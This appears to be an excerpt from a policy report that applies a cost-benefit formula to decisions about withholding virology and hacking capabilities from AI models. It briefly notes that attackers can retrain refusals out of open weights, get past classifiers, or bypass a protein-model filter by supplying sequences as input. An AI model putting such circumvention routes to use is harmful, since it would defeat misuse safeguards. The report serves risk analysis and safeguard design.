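7. Decide, and say which copy of the model the decision covers. Whoever signs it should not be responsible for the launch date. The decision is specific enough if the engineers who read it know which documents to remove.

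8. Record what would reverse the decision, as numbers that someone will check on a set date. A promise to keep the matter under review is too vague, because no particular event would oblige anyone to reopen it.

### The formula

Under the cost-benefit rule, a developer should withhold a capability if

r × H > B + C

H is the expected harm that would remain under the next-best safeguard. r is the share of that harm that withholding would prevent, after allowing for attackers who retrain the model, look up the missing material or use a rival's model. B is the legitimate use that would be lost, and C is the cost of withholding, such as building the filter and training a second version.

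H, B and C have to be in the same unit, here lives a year. If a developer values a life at $10 million, a filter that costs $50 million a year adds 5 lives a year to C. Sales that move to a rival are a loss to the company but mostly not to the public, so an outside judge should leave them out.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate H from the time an attack takes. The developer first estimates the risk without the model, from how long an attack would take and how many people would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with the model and its safeguards, using tests of how long people take to get around the safeguards. The difference is the harm the model adds.

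All numbers in this section without a named source are assumptions. Suppose that each year, five people are willing to spend 12 months trying to cause an epidemic, 15 are willing to spend six months, and 105 are willing to spend one month. Without the model, an attempt takes 12 months. With published weights it takes one month, because the attacker can quickly train away the refusals, so there are 100 extra attempts a year. With a hosted model, getting past good classifiers adds five months, so an attempt takes six months and there are ten extra attempts a year. If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, H is 100 for the open model and 10 for the hosted one.

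Suppose that withholding virology would prevent 60% of the harm from the open model, and that B + C is 25. Then r × H is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is above 25, so the developer should withhold virology. The break-even value of r is 25 / 100 = 0.25. If the developer is confident that r is above that, it doesn't need to know whether r is 0.5 or 0.7.

With the same losses, withholding the capability from the hosted model would break even only at an r of 25 / 10 = 2.5. That is impossible because withholding can't prevent more than all of the harm, and even a perfect filter would save 10 lives but lose 25.

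Even when the analysis favours withholding a capability, the model may still be too dangerous to publish. In the open-weight example, filtering leaves 40 expected deaths a year, so a developer using the earlier threshold of 25 would still have to keep the weights private.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings, and that it struggles with harms nobody can quantify. The objection is fair when r × H is reported as a single precise figure. It is weaker when the formula is used to find the break-even point, which shows how wrong an estimate would have to be before the decision changed. A developer still needs a separate limit for harms too severe or too uncertain to average.

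### Why r depends on the attacker

Withholding stops an attacker only if every other route to the same help also fails. The attacker could retrain the model, give it the missing papers, or use a rival model. If the routes are independent, r is the product of the chances that each one fails:

| | Novice | Funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds by retraining the model | 5% | 80% |
| Succeeds by supplying the missing papers | 15% | 60% |
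| Succeeds with a rival model | 8% | 50% |
| r | 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.74 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04 |

(People who can manage one of these can often manage the others too. In that case more attackers fail at all three, and r is somewhat higher than the product.)

If novices would cause 80% of the harm and funded groups 20%, the overall r is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.6, the figure used for the open model. If the shares were reversed, r would be 0.18. Withholding would then prevent 18 deaths but lead to 25 others, so the developer should not withhold. The result can therefore depend on which actor is named in the first step, even when the model, the filter and the total harm are the same.

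The value of r also falls over time, and it falls fastest for capable attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of a model that already exists, but the reasoning carries over to a capability left out of one. If a group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ a year, the help that a release still adds for that group after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

where q is the full amount of help. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which means they take about 1.05 years on average. A release would still add 39% of the full help to them after one year and 15% after two. An opportunistic attacker with no other route has a λ close to 0, so for that person the release adds nearly all of q however much time passes. The 0.95 is an illustrative setting and not a measurement, so a developer would have to estimate its own.

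### Four cases

In this table, harm from hacking is converted into the same unit as deaths.

| Case | H | r | r × H | B + C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight language model, virology | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 25 | Withhold |
| Closed frontier model, virology | 10 | At most 1 | At most 10 | 25 | Train it and gate access |
| Open protein model, viral proteins | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | Filter, but don't rely on the filter |
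| Open-weight general model, hacking | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Don't filter; host the model or delay the weights |

#### An open-weight language model and virology

Much of the dangerous knowledge here consists of measured facts, the kind that filters remove best. Most of the assumed harm comes from novices, who are unlikely to collect the right papers and retrain the model.

Better lookup is the most likely reason for the decision to change. In the table of attackers, a novice has a 15% chance of succeeding by supplying the missing papers. If better agents raised that above about 65%, r would fall below 0.25 and the filter would no longer be worth using. O'Brien (2026) expects a change of this kind. The developer should record 65% as its trigger and test novices with each new generation of agents. A success rate above that would be a reason to stop publishing weights, because the filter would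 then fail to prevent most of the 100 deaths.

#### A closed frontier model and virology

On these numbers, Wei's preference for classifiers is right by a wide margin. The obvious objection is that stolen weights can be run without the classifiers, so a theft could raise H from 10 towards 100.

But anyone able to steal a frontier model is probably a funded group, for which r is about 0.04, so withholding does little if the thief keeps the weights. It matters much more if the thief posts them online, where novices can get them. The leak would then add 90 to H, and withholding would prevent 60% of that. Even if withholding also prevented all 10 of the original deaths, the benefit would reach 25 only if a leak were at least 28% likely in a given year.

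The answer could also change if a removable module worked at full scale, because approved virologists would keep the capability and B would be small. With B + C at 4 and r at 0.6, leaving the module out of the public version would prevent 6 deaths and be worth doing, though the developer would still train the capability.

#### An open protein model

Here r is low because retraining costs under $80, the viral sequences are public, and people who use these models tend to know how to train them. Filtering still passes the test because it has so little downside.

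The filter still leaves 16 of the 20 expected deaths. The decision to publish depends on whether that is tolerable, which is almost the same question the developer would face without a filter. Maiwald and colleagues point out that some protein models use related sequences as input when they run. A user might get around the filter on such a model by supplying viral sequences, without any retraining, which would lower r further.

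#### A general model and hacking

Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro provides real numbers for part of this case. According to Maier, the model received a short hint, along with the source code and compiled program of software with a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. Moonshot found that this skill had risen steadily during post-training and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning.

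*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. Further training raised that to 90.5%, and removing the security data lowered the score by only 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the gain. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

Rival models shrink the effect further. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who can't get the unfiltered Kimi can use DeepSeek's model and lose only 4.8 points out of 90.5, which gives an r of about 0.05. (This treats harm as proportional to the share of tasks solved, which is crude.)

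The filter also makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Outsiders can't calculate B without programming scores for the unfiltered version. If B + C is 10, the filter does twice as much harm as good, and if it is below 5, the filter is worth having.

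A method that removes exploit writing without weakening other programming skills would reverse this decision, if a comparison of the same model with and without the method showed that it worked. Until then, a developer worried about hacking has to control who can use the model or when its weights are released.

### What a developer can take back

A developer that withholds virology text from training and later regrets it can train the model on that text and publish a new version. If it instead includes the text and publishes the weights, it cannot undo the release. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the means of control that a developer gives up by publishing weights as "lost permanently".

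This difference can settle a close case. Suppose B + C is 25 a year, and r × H is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The average is 25, so the formula gives a tie. Suppose also that a year of testing will reveal the true figure. If the developer publishes the full model now, it cannot reverse the decision. If it withholds the capability for a year, it does no better or worse on average during that year. It then keeps withholding if the figure is 40, which gains 15 a year, and teaches the model the material if the figure is 10. The chance to choose is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 a year from the second year on, minus the cost of teaching the material late, so the developer should withhold.

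The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody plans to run the tests, the developer will face the same tie a year later. The argument also applies mainly to published weights, because a developer that hosts its model can switch a capability off at any time. Withholding causes permanent losses too, such as the lives that a year of faster vaccine research would have saved. But B already includes those losses, and if B is large, the case wasn't close.

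#### When competition outweighs it

If a rival will soon publish an equivalent model, withholding prevents harm only until then. In the open-weight example, withholding prevents 60 deaths a year. Suppose the loss of 25 consists of 15 a year from lost use and a one-off loss of 10. If the rival's model arrives after six months, withholding prevents 30 deaths and the loss is 7.5 + 10 = 17.5, so withholding is still worthwhile. If the model arrives after two months, withholding prevents 10 deaths and the loss is 2.5 + 10 = 12.5, so withholding is not worthwhile.

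UK AISI measured how soon open models catch up with the best closed ones at hacking. In mid-2026 the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A developer that would be first to publish a new level of hacking skill can therefore give defenders some extra months by holding back, but probably not years. It should base this step on releases that rivals have announced or that have a clear precedent, because any developer can claim that someone else is about to publish.

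#### When lost defensive work outweighs it

Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders, who have less money and fewer contacts, take 1.43 years. Withholding would therefore give these attackers a lead of about four and a half months. Commey stresses that this alone doesn't make release the better choice, since release also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be undone. But the lost defensive work can matter more than keeping the decision reversible when most of the danger comes from well-funded groups and most of the protection comes from thousands of small software teams, as may be true of hacking.

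Giving selected defenders the full model before publishing it avoids part of this problem. They gain a real head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the wait in years. If defenders take three months on average, μ is 4. With Commey's λ of 0.95, a six-month wait gives them a 74% chance of finishing in time. A two-week wait, about as long as the one Z.ai planned between launching GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, gives them 14%.
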